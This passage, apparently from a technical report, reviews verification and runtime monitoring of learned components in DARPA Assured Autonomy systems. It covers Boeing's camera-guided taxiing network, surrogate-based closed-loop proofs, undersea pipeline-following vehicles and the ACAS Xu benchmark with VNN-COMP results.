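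To test this explanation, they ran a series under a cloudless sky, varying only the time of day, and then repeated it with shadows switched off, which would be impossible at a real airfield. Without shadows, the afternoon swings in performance disappeared.

They also reran the failed runs using the true cross-track and heading errors instead of the network's estimates. Every run then met the weakened requirement, so the network caused the failures, not the controller.

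Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions on images from their own scenes, using no more images than the original training set had contained:

| Version of the network | Met the weakened requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly drawn scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

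Choosing scenes spread evenly over the six parameters cut runway departures from 3.9% to 0.6% without adding images. The last two rows differ by about four aircraft in 4,000, too few to tell which version is less likely to leave the runway.

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but the crossing remained a problem. Even the version with extra crossing scenes typically strayed several metres there, and it did worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, the researchers added 20% more images, all from around the crossing, to the 82% version's training set. The pass rate fell to 73%, so adding training images from the place where a network fails worst can lower its overall performance.

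The retrained networks also had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained and tested on much the same mix of scenes in the same simulator. The improvement is real within X-Plane, but Fremont and colleagues did not test it anywhere else. They call the remaining 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, though Boeing never intended this prototype for service.

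### On a real aircraft

At the end of the programme's first phase, teams from Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT tested their tools with Boeing, first on a simulation rig and then on a small test aircraft. DARPA reported that during the live exercise the software detected an obstacle on the runway and routed the aircraft around it. It also detected when the camera's feed was noisy or obscured, and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

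DARPA gave no distances from the centreline, so outsiders cannot tell whether the aircraft met Boeing's 1.5-metre requirement. It also did not give the number of runs, missed obstacles or needless stops, the weather, or the version of the network on board. The account shows that both responses worked at least once on a physical aircraft.

A noisy or covered camera is also a fairly easy fault to recognise, because the picture looks wrong. The failures in X-Plane, however, came from sharp pictures of a sunny runway with a shadow on it. Boeing could easily have checked for this failure by taxiing along the same stretch under a clear sky at 11 a.m. and 3 p.m. and comparing the deviations. DARPA did not mention the result of any such test.

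### Shrinking the picture until a proof fits

Formal verification could cover the pictures that simulated runs leave untested, but it struggles with pictures of a realistic size.

Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, met this limit with another Boeing network from the programme, which sorts colour pictures of 255 by 255 pixels into people, vehicles and unfamiliar objects. They took 20 pictures that the network classified correctly and tested whether changing each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$ could alter the classification. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, their software proved that no such change could alter the classification of any of the 20, taking about 40 minutes per picture. For 0.001, it proved this for six pictures, found counterexamples for two and reached its two-hour time limit on the other 12. For 0.01,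 it proved this for none.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, neighbouring shades in an 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so all the successful proofs concern changes too small for an 8-bit camera to record. The proofs also cover open-loop properties of single images, whereas a taxiing aircraft steers by thousands of images in a row.

Katz and colleagues wanted a closed-loop proof, so they made the problem much smaller. A full-size taxiing network from the same programme uses colour images of 360 by 200 pixels as input, or 216,000 numbers. They used a small research network for the same task, now known as TinyTaxiNet, whose input is a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. Software first crops and shrinks each image and shifts its average brightness to a fixed value.

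Nobody can list all the pictures that look like a runway, even when the pictures are this small, so the researchers replaced the camera with a perception surrogate, a conditional *generative adversarial network* (GAN). A GAN is trained by making two networks compete. A generator produces pictures, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. This GAN is conditional, so its generator produces a picture for a given cross-track and heading error. The generator also takes two random numbers, which account for anything else that varies between pictures, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. The "real" pictures were 10,000 X-Plane images from a single 200-metre stretch of runway.

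This generator contained layers that most verification tools cannot handle, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller, simpler network to imitate it and used that network in the proof. They also narrowed the range of the random numbers from ±1 to ±0.8, after early results showed that extreme values often produced pictures with visible flaws. The excluded pictures were probably unrealistic, but the researchers made this change after seeing how the verification had gone, so the result also assumes that these pictures can be left out.

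The proof works as follows. The researchers join the generator to TinyTaxiNet, which gives one network with four inputs: the cross-track error, the heading error and the two random numbers. They divide all combinations of cross-track and heading error into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool calculates the smallest and largest steering angle that any state in the cell, with any allowed picture, could produce. Two equations then give the aircraft's next position and heading:

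$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi$$

The speed $v$ is 5 metres per second, the distance $L$ between the front and back wheels is 5 metres, and $\Delta t$ is the time step. The researchers use these equations to find every cell the aircraft might reach next, then every cell it might reach after that, and so on. A starting cell is safe if no path found this way leads off the runway.

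Katz and colleagues proved this for every starting position on the runway, provided that the heading error is reasonably small. For cells near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, the analysis is inconclusive. They also proved that an aircraft starting within ten metres of the centreline and ten degrees of the runway's direction reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. Written out, the first result is

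$$\forall s_0 \in S,\quad \forall z_0, z_1, z_2, \ldots \in [-0.8,\,0.8]^2:\quad |p_t| \le 10 \text{ metres at every step } t$$

where $S$ is the set of safe starting states and $z_t$ stands for the two random numbers at step $t$.

In one respect this is stronger than any test. The random numbers can take any allowed values at every step, so the proof includes sequences of pictures that no real runway would produce, such as a centreline dash that jumps back and forth. Its limits come from what the researchers replaced:

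| On the aircraft | In the proof |
|---|---|
| Boeing's full-size network | TinyTaxiNet, with 128 inputs |
| Pictures from the wing camera, along the whole runway | Generated pictures, based on X-Plane images of one 200-metre stretch |
| A moving aircraft, with wind and tyre slip | Two equations at constant speed |
| Requirement: within 1.5 metres of the centreline | Property: within 10 metres of the centreline |

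Fremont and colleagues saw the aircraft leave the runway in 9.1% of their runs, while Katz and colleagues proved that, from most starting states, theirs could not. These results do not conflict, because the proof covers neither cause of failure that the simulated runs uncovered. Its pictures come from a 200-metre stretch that begins about 300 metres down the runway, so they include nothing like the crossing at 1,450 metres. Katz and colleagues also leave other times of day and other weather to future work, so the proof does not cover moving shadows.

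Katz and colleagues did check one step, how closely the generator could match the pictures it was trained on. For each training picture, they calculated the distance to the most similar picture the generator could produce. Even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. This is good evidence that the generator can approximate its X-Plane training pictures, but not that it can approximate pictures from a real camera.

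Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, later made the proof more precise. The older method rounds its result up to whole cells after every step, and the rounding accumulates. They analysed two steps at once and tracked how the steering depends on the aircraft's state, which reduced the final region near the centreline from 661 cells to 240. They used the same kind of generated pictures, so their proof has the same limits.

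### A car that has to brake

Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder benchmark, in which a car has to stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. A surrogate generates 32-by-32-pixel images, a network uses them to estimate the distance to the vehicle, and a learned controller sets the brakes 20 times per second. The starting distance is up to 60 metres and the speed up to 30 metres per second. They divided the combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells.

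Their simulations found crashes in 3,463 cells, but the network caused few of them. In the benchmark's model, full braking slows the car at about 7.9 m/s², so it needs 57 metres to stop from top speed. In roughly 31% of combinations of distance and speed, no controller could stop the car in time.

Cai and colleagues proved 2,669 of the other cells safe and could not decide 3,868, or about 38% of the total. When they analysed one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, even for a car that is barely moving and almost 60 metres from the obstacle. Such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in a twentieth of a second, but each cell is 60 centimetres wide. Because the car might have crossed into the next cell, the analysis then treats every position in that cell as possible. After about a hundred such steps, the analysis can no longer rule out a collision. Analysing three steps at once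 reduced this effect enough to prove the 2,669 cells safe.

They then tried a car that updates its brakes only five times per second. It crashed in 4.4% more cells than the original, but the share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% to 3.5% because there were fewer steps at which to round. A programme that scored teams by the share of cells they resolve would have given this car a higher score than the original, even though it crashed in more cells.

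In September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett resolved the whole benchmark at the original 20 updates per second in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found crashes in the remaining 3,464. The usual forward analysis alone settled 2,208 of the 3,867 newly proved cells, and combining it with an analysis that works backwards from a collision settled another 1,105. In the combined analysis, a cell is safe if the states reachable from it by a certain moment do not overlap with the states that could still lead to a crash. The calculation took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor, nearly all of it on the cells that Cai and colleagues had left open.

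Akinwande and colleagues also proposed a better surrogate, a *world model* whose extra inputs can be physical quantities. In the colour version of the braking benchmark, the only such input is the sun's height, from 0 to 90 degrees. Engineers can therefore see which lighting conditions a proof covers, which they cannot do with a GAN, whose extra inputs are random numbers.

For taxiing, Akinwande and colleagues tested only how closely their model's pictures matched those from X-Plane, and ran no new proof. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, their model scored 0.904 on pictures it had not seen in training. The generator that Katz and colleagues used in their proof scored 0.849, even though it had been trained on those pictures. All the X-Plane pictures came from the original 10,000, so the closer match does not extend coverage to shadows or runway crossings.

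The complete braking result also uses Cai and colleagues' older GAN, whose pictures are much less faithful than the new model's (0.449 against 0.713 for greyscale). With the new colour model, Akinwande and colleagues have so far resolved a little over 80% of the cells and have not yet analysed most of the rest.

They got that far by replacing the benchmark's distance-estimating network with one that is easier to verify. In a side experiment that gave each network about ten hours of computing, they proved 120 cells safe with the replacement and ten with the original, though the original's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate. An engineer who has to deliver proofs may therefore choose the less accurate network. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their surrogates to a real camera.

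### Confidence during the taxi run

Proofs about a surrogate may not hold for camera images that the surrogate never produced, so the aircraft also needs monitoring while it operates. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) sets two goals for this monitoring, to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and to avoid unnecessary stops. The company's engineers planned several different monitors based on conventional algorithms that can be verified. They also questioned whether the monitors and the backup would be easier to verify than the network.

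This is difficult, for example, for a monitor that checks the aircraft's position, because it has to get the position from something other than the network. If that source is accurate enough to enforce a limit of 1.5 metres, the aircraft could steer by it alone and would not need the network. A less accurate source can still distinguish the runway from the grass, which is enough to prevent the worst outcome but not to meet Boeing's requirement.

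Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration in which the monitors kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network. The demonstration was built on an industry standard for bounding the behaviour of complex systems. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the phase 1 demonstration used a simulated defect. This is a sensible first test, since a monitor that misses a planted fault is useless, but it doesn't show how many naturally occurring faults, like the shadow, the monitors would catch.

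In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai instead calculated, during the taxi run, the probability that the aircraft is within a set distance of the centreline. They describe their test system only as an unmanned aircraft from an industrial collaborator. It was very probably Boeing's, because it has the same wing camera and two estimates, and the researchers worked under an Assured Autonomy contract for SGT, one of Boeing's partners in the live exercise. Their limit is two metres rather than Boeing's 1.5, so their figures do not apply directly to its requirement.

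In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, they had started with the network alone, training a Gaussian process model to predict its error for each picture. Under the conditions the model was trained on, 91% of the actual errors fell within two standard deviations of the prediction, compared with about 95% for a perfectly calibrated model. The model's uncertainty rose noticeably in fog and evening light, which could serve as a warning. But an aircraft can stray from the centreline even when its network is accurate, so the researchers moved on to the whole system.

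The later model divides the runway's width into nine bands and estimates the probability that the aircraft is in each. It updates these probabilities using the network's two estimates, a detector for unfamiliar pictures, and the output of 280 decision trees (simple learned classifiers) applied to the same picture. It also predicts the probabilities up to two seconds ahead, roughly the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after passing the two-metre limit. The assurance measure is the total probability of the bands inside the limit. If the probability of being outside reaches 30%, the claim that the aircraft is taxiing safely no longer holds. Software uses the measure and the aircraft's current state to choose between continuing, slowing down and stopping.

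Asaadi and colleagues tested the measure in a flight simulator under conditions that neither it nor the network had met before. They compared it with simply trusting the network's own estimate of the offset:

| Network's training scenes | Test scene | Breaches caught: network | Breaches caught: measure | False alarms: network | False alarms: measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Clear, 7:30 am | 95% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
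| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Clear, 10:15 am | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Afternoon, clear and overcast | Overcast, 7:30 am | 85% | 100% | 13% | 0% |
| Morning and afternoon, clear only | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% | 0% | 20% |
| Morning and afternoon, clear only | Clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2% |

A breach here means the aircraft is actually more than two metres from the centreline, and a false alarm is a warning given when it is within two metres. The most striking result is in the fourth row, where a network trained without any overcast scenes missed 99% of the breaches under cloud, and the measure caught nearly all of them.

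The perfect scores in the first three rows call for some caution, because the measure's decision trees were trained on about 37,000 pictures from the same simulator and take their input from the same camera as the network. A fault that spoils the picture can cause errors in both, unless the detector for unfamiliar pictures flags it.

The researchers set the 30% threshold with their industrial partner's engineers, who had to weigh the risk of leaving the runway against that of stopping too often. In the overcast test, that threshold still produced a warning for one in five pictures taken while the aircraft was where it should be.

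## The undersea vehicle that follows a pipeline

In the third of Assured Autonomy's domains, an undersea vehicle had to inspect infrastructure on the seafloor along a set path, without a map, in an area it had never encountered. Radio barely travels through seawater, so the vehicle has no GPS and can exchange very little data with people at the surface. Help is also much further away than it is for a taxiing aircraft, which can stop if its camera fails and wait for someone to drive out to it.

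Trials at sea are also slow. In DARPA's account of the first phase, Neema noted that things move more slowly under water and missions take longer. A team that needs a boat and calm weather for every few runs will never collect thousands of them, so it has more to gain than most teams from replacing physical trials with analysis.

Northrop Grumman led the evaluation, and Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania developed the technology. They used machine learning for control and for perception, including reading sonar images.

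### Two simulated vehicles

DARPA demonstrated the technology on an undersea vehicle, but the detailed results come from simulators, and the two universities simulated different vehicles.

Vanderbilt used the BlueROV2, a small, cheap vehicle with six thrusters that a person normally steers through a cable. *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) describes an autonomous version in simulation. Its side-scan sonar sends sound out to both sides and builds an image of the seabed line by line as the vehicle moves. A neural network labels each part of the image as pipeline, seabed or something else, and the software estimates the pipe's position from the labels. Another network filters noise from the forward-looking sonar, which detects obstacles.

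Pennsylvania's vehicle steers with fins. According to *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), its learned component is the controller, a network that takes the vehicle's distance and heading relative to the pipe and chooses a turn every two seconds. Northrop Grumman helped develop the simulator.

The sonar images are a proxy too. According to Vanderbilt University's project web page, *BlueROV2 Autonomy*, the simulated side-scan sonar is based on a laser sensor. This reproduces the geometry, including the shadows behind objects and the blind strip under the vehicle. Real sound also bends where the water temperature changes and echoes off the surface, so a network that performs well on the simulated images may do worse at sea.

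### Slowing down when the picture looks strange

Engineers at Vanderbilt University built the vehicle's software with their ALC ("assurance-based learning-enabled cyber-physical systems") toolchain. They use it to model the vehicle, collect data, train and verify the networks, and write the assurance case. *ALC Toolchain* describes the assurance case as a diagram linked to the evidence and the system model. If someone retrains the sonar network, an engineer can follow the links to find the claims that relied on the old one.

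A runtime monitor compares the sonar images with the network's training data. If the images start to differ from that data, the vehicle slows to its minimum speed. If they differ even more, the software stops estimating the pipe's position. Once the images look normal again, the software resumes its estimates and the vehicle returns to full speed. A vehicle that has lost the pipe for two minutes circles and searches for it. Stojcsics and colleagues chose such a long delay because sediment covers pipelines in places, and a buried pipe can't be distinguished from a lost one in the sonar images.

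This response is gentler than stopping and might avoid some of the needless interruptions that DARPA later complained about. But Stojcsics and colleagues give no figures for how well the sonar monitor works. They tested a different monitor, for thruster faults, on missions between waypoints with no pipeline to follow.

In those experiments a network reads the commands sent to the thrusters and the speeds at which they turn, and decides which thruster is faulty and how badly. The monitor then judges whether to trust the answer, using a method called *conformal prediction*. It gives each reading a strangeness score $\alpha$ for every possible diagnosis $j$, and compares the score with those of a stored set $A$ of calibration examples:

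$$p_j = \frac{\text{number of examples in } A \text{ at least as strange as the new reading}}{\text{number of examples in } A}$$

If only 2 of 100 stored examples are as strange, $p_j$ is 0.02 and the diagnosis fits poorly. The software combines the value for the network's chosen diagnosis with the highest value among the alternatives and rejects that diagnosis if the result falls below a threshold.

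The filter produced a useful gain, raising the share of correct answers from about 84% for the network alone to about 94.5% among the answers it accepted. It rejected 12.5% of all answers, most of them wrong. The paper reports the gain as a rise in recall from 84.05% to 98.37%, but the figures in its table suggest that these percentages measure different things. The first is the share of the network's answers that were correct, and the second is the share of those correct answers that the filter accepted.

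When the software rejects an answer, it continues as if the thrusters were healthy. This is reasonable for one reading, because another arrives a second later, but could be dangerous if a new kind of fault kept producing strange readings.

Once the software accepts a diagnosis of a mild fault, it weakens the opposite thruster to match, so the vehicle doesn't veer. For a severe fault, it switches both off. Stojcsics and colleagues ran 60 missions covering 20 fault settings. The vehicle failed to finish 27 of them within the time limit without fault handling, and six with it. All six had a rear thruster at 41% of its normal efficiency. The correction came 2.4 seconds after the fault on average. The slowest took 8.4 seconds and was for one of the mildest faults.

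### Watching the assumptions behind a proof

The Pennsylvania researchers started from a formal proof that their controller keeps the vehicle safe, and monitored the proof's two assumptions: that the vehicle's position and heading lie in the region where the proof succeeded, and that the vehicle moves as a simplified model predicts. A monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and the simplest way to combine the two probabilities is to multiply them.

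They tested this in 194 simulated runs in which the vehicle headed towards the pipe and had to turn sharply to avoid getting too close. A fin jammed in a third of the runs, on average. When the assumptions failed, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, so these were the right assumptions to watch. The combined confidence scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means every safe moment gets a higher confidence than every unsafe one. The two monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66 separately.

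The confidence values are less reliable as probabilities. They differed from the observed frequency of safe outcomes by about 11 percentage points on average, and by 34 in the worst of ten confidence bands. An operator could use them as an early warning, but should not take "90% confident" to mean a 90% chance of a safe outcome.

"Safe" also has an unusual meaning here. The vehicle counts as safe if it stays between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds, because that is the range of its side-looking sonar. A vehicle 60 metres away can't detect the pipe but may be in no danger, while one that hits a rock 20 metres from the pipe still counts as safe. The property has good construct validity as a measure of whether the inspection can continue, but rather poor construct validity as a measure of safety.

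### A risk estimate that changes during the mission

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) provides a form of dynamic assurance by recalculating a vehicle's risk of an accident throughout the mission. If the risk rises above a set threshold, the vehicle can respond, for example by surfacing.

They begin with a *bow-tie diagram*, which shows how a common event can develop into an accident and which barriers might prevent it. For the BlueROV2, the initial event is an obstacle appearing less than 30 metres away. Control is lost if the obstacle comes within 5 metres, and the accident is a collision. The collision rate in the current state $s$ is

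$$R(\text{collision} \mid s) = R(\text{obstacle} \mid s)\,\prod_i \bigl(1 - P(b_i \mid s)\bigr)$$

where $P(b_i \mid s)$ is the probability that barrier $i$ works. The state includes known faults, outside conditions and the outputs of the runtime monitors.

Suppose obstacles appear twice an hour, normal avoidance works 90% of the time and an emergency manoeuvre works 80% of the time. The expected rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 collisions per hour. If a damaged thruster reduces normal avoidance to 70%, the rate triples to 0.12. The formula assumes that the two barriers fail independently once the vehicle's state is known. If both manoeuvres use the same thrusters, a fault that the monitors miss would weaken both barriers and make the estimate too low.

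Hartsell and colleagues fitted the undersea model using 350 simulations and showed one run. In that run, a thruster dropped to 60% efficiency after 45 seconds, and the estimated probability of a collision rose to 0.25. It fell to 0.15 after the software rebalanced the thrusters. The estimate moved in the right direction both times, but one run is not enough to tell whether vehicles in that state collide 25% of the time. The researchers said they were still validating the estimate over a large number of runs.

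The comparison with actual outcomes comes from a simulated car. Hartsell and colleagues ran it 608 times in varying weather and with camera faults, and counted the collisions. They then compared ReSonAte's changing estimate with a constant rate of 0.829 collisions per minute, the average they had observed. The log likelihood, which measures how well a set of predictions fits the outcomes, was −709.8 for the changing estimate and −740.7 for the constant one. (Closer to zero is better.)

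Over 608 runs, a difference of 30.9 means that each run's outcome was, on average, about 5% more probable under ReSonAte's estimate. The improvement is real, since the constant rate was chosen with hindsight, but a constant is a weak baseline because it ignores heavy rain and a blocked camera. ReSonAte also tended to overestimate the risk when it predicted more than one collision per minute. The car crashed almost once a minute, which supplied plenty of data, but the accidents that matter on a finished vehicle are rare. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest steering future simulations towards rare combinations of conditions.

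The car's figures also show that the result on DARPA's overhead metric depends heavily on whether overhead is measured by time or by processor use. ReSonAte's own calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that feed it lengthened each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds, so monitoring took up almost 90% of the cycle. Average processor use rose by only about one percentage point, which would easily have met the final target of 10%. These tests ran on a desktop computer with four graphics cards, while the BlueROV2 is meant to carry a Raspberry Pi or a small Nvidia board.

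### Faster missions and safer ones

Some of the published metrics describe how well the vehicle does its job, and others how well its safeguards work:

| Metric | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 33 of 60 without fault handling, 54 of 60 with it | Mission |
| Average distance from the planned path | 5.75 m without fault handling, about 2.0 m with it | Mission |
| Average time of completed missions | 90.55 s without fault handling, 88.21 s with it | Mission |
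| Energy | "Significantly" lower, according to DARPA | Mission |
| Pipeline coverage | No figure; the nearest measure is Pennsylvania's 10–50 m band | Mission |
| Delay before correcting a thruster fault | 2.4 s on average | Assurance |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | About 5% of all diagnoses | Assurance |
| False alarms | Mostly eliminated by a later update, according to Vanderbilt; no rate given | Assurance |
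| Ranking of safe above unsafe moments | 0.82 | Assurance |

(Stojcsics and colleagues give 1.63 metres for the distance with fault handling, but that average leaves out the two fault settings in which every run failed. Their 5.75 metres includes the failures, so the table does too.)

DARPA claimed that mission time and energy fell "significantly" in the undersea demonstration, but it gave no figures. The baseline seems to have been the usual method, in which people write detailed instructions, send the vehicle on several missions and analyse the data themselves. With the learned component, the vehicle needed only basic guidance and did the work in one mission.

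Much of that saving could come from combining the missions, which cuts out repeated journeys and the wait for analysts. A vehicle that followed the pipe using hand-written rules might have saved as much. Northrop Grumman would have had to run such a vehicle over the same course to show what learning contributed.

The claim also has little bearing on safety. A shorter mission leaves less time for something to break, but the quickest way to improve a score for mission time would be to remove the monitor that slows the vehicle when its sonar images look strange. In the thruster experiments, fault handling prevented 21 of the 27 failures but shortened the average mission time by less than 3%, because the average covers only completed missions.

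### A case study for other researchers

Vanderbilt's team publicly released the toolchain and the simulated vehicle in March 2023, according to the project's GitHub page (AbLECPS, 2023). AbLECPS's *Challenge Problems* lists pipe tracking, thruster faults and waypoint missions among the examples, so outsiders can rerun them and change the conditions.

The problem reached a wider group as one of 11 case studies at the 2024 workshop behind the report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*. That report presents it as a useful example of a hard setting, with currents, partly known dynamics, slow sonar updates and no GPS. It describes the combination of a structured safety argument, verification of the sonar networks and checks on parts of the closed loop as a strength of the case. It also mentions software that calculates, during the mission, where the vehicle could go next. In Vanderbilt's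 simulator, if this software predicts a collision, the vehicle abandons its course and rises straight to the surface.

This is only modest evidence that outsiders have adopted the problem. One workshop participant, Taylor Johnson, works at Vanderbilt and co-wrote early papers on the toolchain. The report's source for the case is about small unmanned aircraft. The report also lists curated benchmark case studies and standard scoring rubrics among the things the field should produce in the next ten years, and calls the simulation-to-reality gap a major obstacle.

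Part of that gap in the pipeline problem is scale. In one released scenario, AbLECPS's *Challenge Problem 1*, the vehicle turns back 50 metres from its starting point, while real pipelines can run for hundreds of kilometres. Stojcsics and colleagues note that the BlueROV2's battery could not sustain the long inspections that larger, torpedo-shaped vehicles carry out. The problem also simplifies the mission's purpose. Pennsylvania's researchers describe a vehicle that inspects a pipeline for cracks, but none of the metrics in the table counts the cracks it found or missed.

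## ACAS Xu: collision-avoidance networks as a verification benchmark

One of the most popular benchmarks in neural-network verification is a set of networks with no vehicle attached. They come from work on ACAS X, a family of systems that help aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. The Xu variant, for unmanned aircraft, advises its own aircraft to turn when another aircraft, the *intruder*, comes near. The designers calculated in advance which advice works best in each situation and stored the answers in a very large table. In 2016 researchers compressed the table about a thousandfold by training 45 small neural networks to reproduce it.

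These networks are an early research prototype, as noted in the title of the best-known closed-loop study of them, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022). The standardised ACAS Xu is a different system, so flaws found in the networks and proofs about them cannot be assumed to apply to it.

Each network takes five numbers: the distance $\rho$ and direction $\theta$ to the intruder, the intruder's heading $\psi$ relative to the own aircraft's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores each of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" (COC) means that no turn is needed. The others are weak turns to the left or right, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong turns to the left or right, at 3 degrees per second. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score and repeats the calculation every second.

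The system chooses among 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine settings for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Because they take five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, the networks were small enough for the verification tools of the time, but they served the serious purpose of avoiding aircraft collisions.

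### One property of one network

In 2017 the developers of Reluplex, an early verification tool, published ten properties that the networks ought to have. According to the third, if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the own aircraft, the network advises a turn. Let $X$ be the set of inputs that fit this description, and $N_a(x)$ the score that the network gives to advisory $a$ for input $x$. Then the property is

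$$\forall x \in X:\quad N_{\text{COC}}(x) > \min\{N_{\text{WL}}(x),\, N_{\text{WR}}(x),\, N_{\text{SL}}(x),\, N_{\text{SR}}(x)\}$$

where W and S stand for weak and strong, and L and R for left and right. In other words, "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score.

This is an open-loop property, so a network can satisfy it at every moment while the aircraft flies almost straight at the intruder. This would happen, for example, if the network alternated every second between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn.

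Even so, the property is hard to prove. $X$ contains infinitely many inputs, and each neuron passes on its input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If the behavior of every neuron were fixed, the network would reduce to a linear formula, but 300 neurons allow $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

Most current tools get around this with *branch and bound*. They calculate a guaranteed range for every neuron over the whole of $X$, which shows that many neurons behave in only one way. This also gives a range for each score. If the score for COC is at least 0.4 throughout $X$, and the score for a strong left turn is at most 0.3, the property holds. If the ranges overlap, the tool splits $X$ into smaller pieces, or treats the two behaviours of one neuron separately, and repeats the calculation.

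Every such question has a definite answer, so researchers could compare tools by counting the properties each one settled. They also compared running times, because a tool that takes days to check 300 neurons is unlikely to handle a network thousands of times larger. Time was therefore a proxy for scalability, which DARPA tried to measure by counting dimensions. In the original experiments, some checks took seconds, others took days, and some did not finish.

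### Where the contest stands

Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost. For ACAS Xu, each tool checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 questions, or *instances*. A tool has 116 seconds per instance.

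A tool earns ten points for a correct answer, whether it proves the property or finds a counterexample. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer and none for running out of time. Speed earned no bonus in 2025 or 2026, so a tool that answered in one second scored the same as one that took 100.

The field is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams. A year later, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, counted eleven, which entered 13 tools. A selection of their ACAS Xu results:

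| Tool | Properties reported to hold | Counterexamples found | Penalties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1,860 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1,860 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 0 | 1,860 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 0 | 1,840 |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 0 | 1,570 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 0 | 920 |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 46 | −6,050 |

Three tools solved every instance, so the benchmark no longer separates the best ones. PyRAT and Vibecheck took at most six seconds on each of the first 55 instances. Vibecheck's developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and it came second in the contest overall. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that one of the organisers entered partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. It solved only half the instances, so ACAS Xu still requires more than a basic tool.

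(Agate's score is less informative than it looks. A last-minute bug spoiled the format of its counterexamples.)

SobolBox has the oddest result in the table because it earned 84% of the available points without proving anything. The tool tries many inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". None of these 115 answers was penalized. On this benchmark, the contest awards points for correct answers, and a good search often finds them without a proof.

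When a tool wrongly claims that a property holds, the organisers catch the error only if another tool produces a counterexample. This works well for ACAS Xu, where three strong tools agree on every instance. An engineer with a new network and only one tool has no such check. As a remedy, Ladner and colleagues suggest a longer-term goal of requiring tools to output proofs that other software can check.

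Even a counterexample can be disputed, because verification tools usually reason about exact numbers, while a computer running the network rounds them. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by up to a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could be counted correct. Since 2026, the input has had to meet its conditions exactly. If the output misses its conditions by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers no longer use that counterexample to penalise a rival tool.

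The 47 counterexamples also mean that the networks fail a quarter of the checks. This is not a problem in the contest, because the networks are a benchmark and have to stay the same from year to year. In an aircraft programme, someone would have to decide whether each violation was dangerous and then repair the network.

The organisers have started to add harder benchmarks. One of them, Relusplitter, rewrites existing networks, including some from ACAS Xu, into equivalent ones that are harder to verify. Two tools solved all 120 of its instances. The organisers have also added two sets of 50 instances derived from ACAS Xu but have not yet published descriptions of them. α,β-CROWN solved every instance in both sets.

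### Searching backwards from a collision

None of these scores measures whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice would avoid a collision. Bak and Tran set out to prove that it would under favorable conditions. In their model, the sensors are perfect, the own aircraft follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight ahead at constant speed. A real system would face much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

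An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about ten nautical miles) apart, outside the system's range. It counts as a collision if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, which pilots call a near mid-air collision. The own aircraft may fly at 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at up to 1,200.

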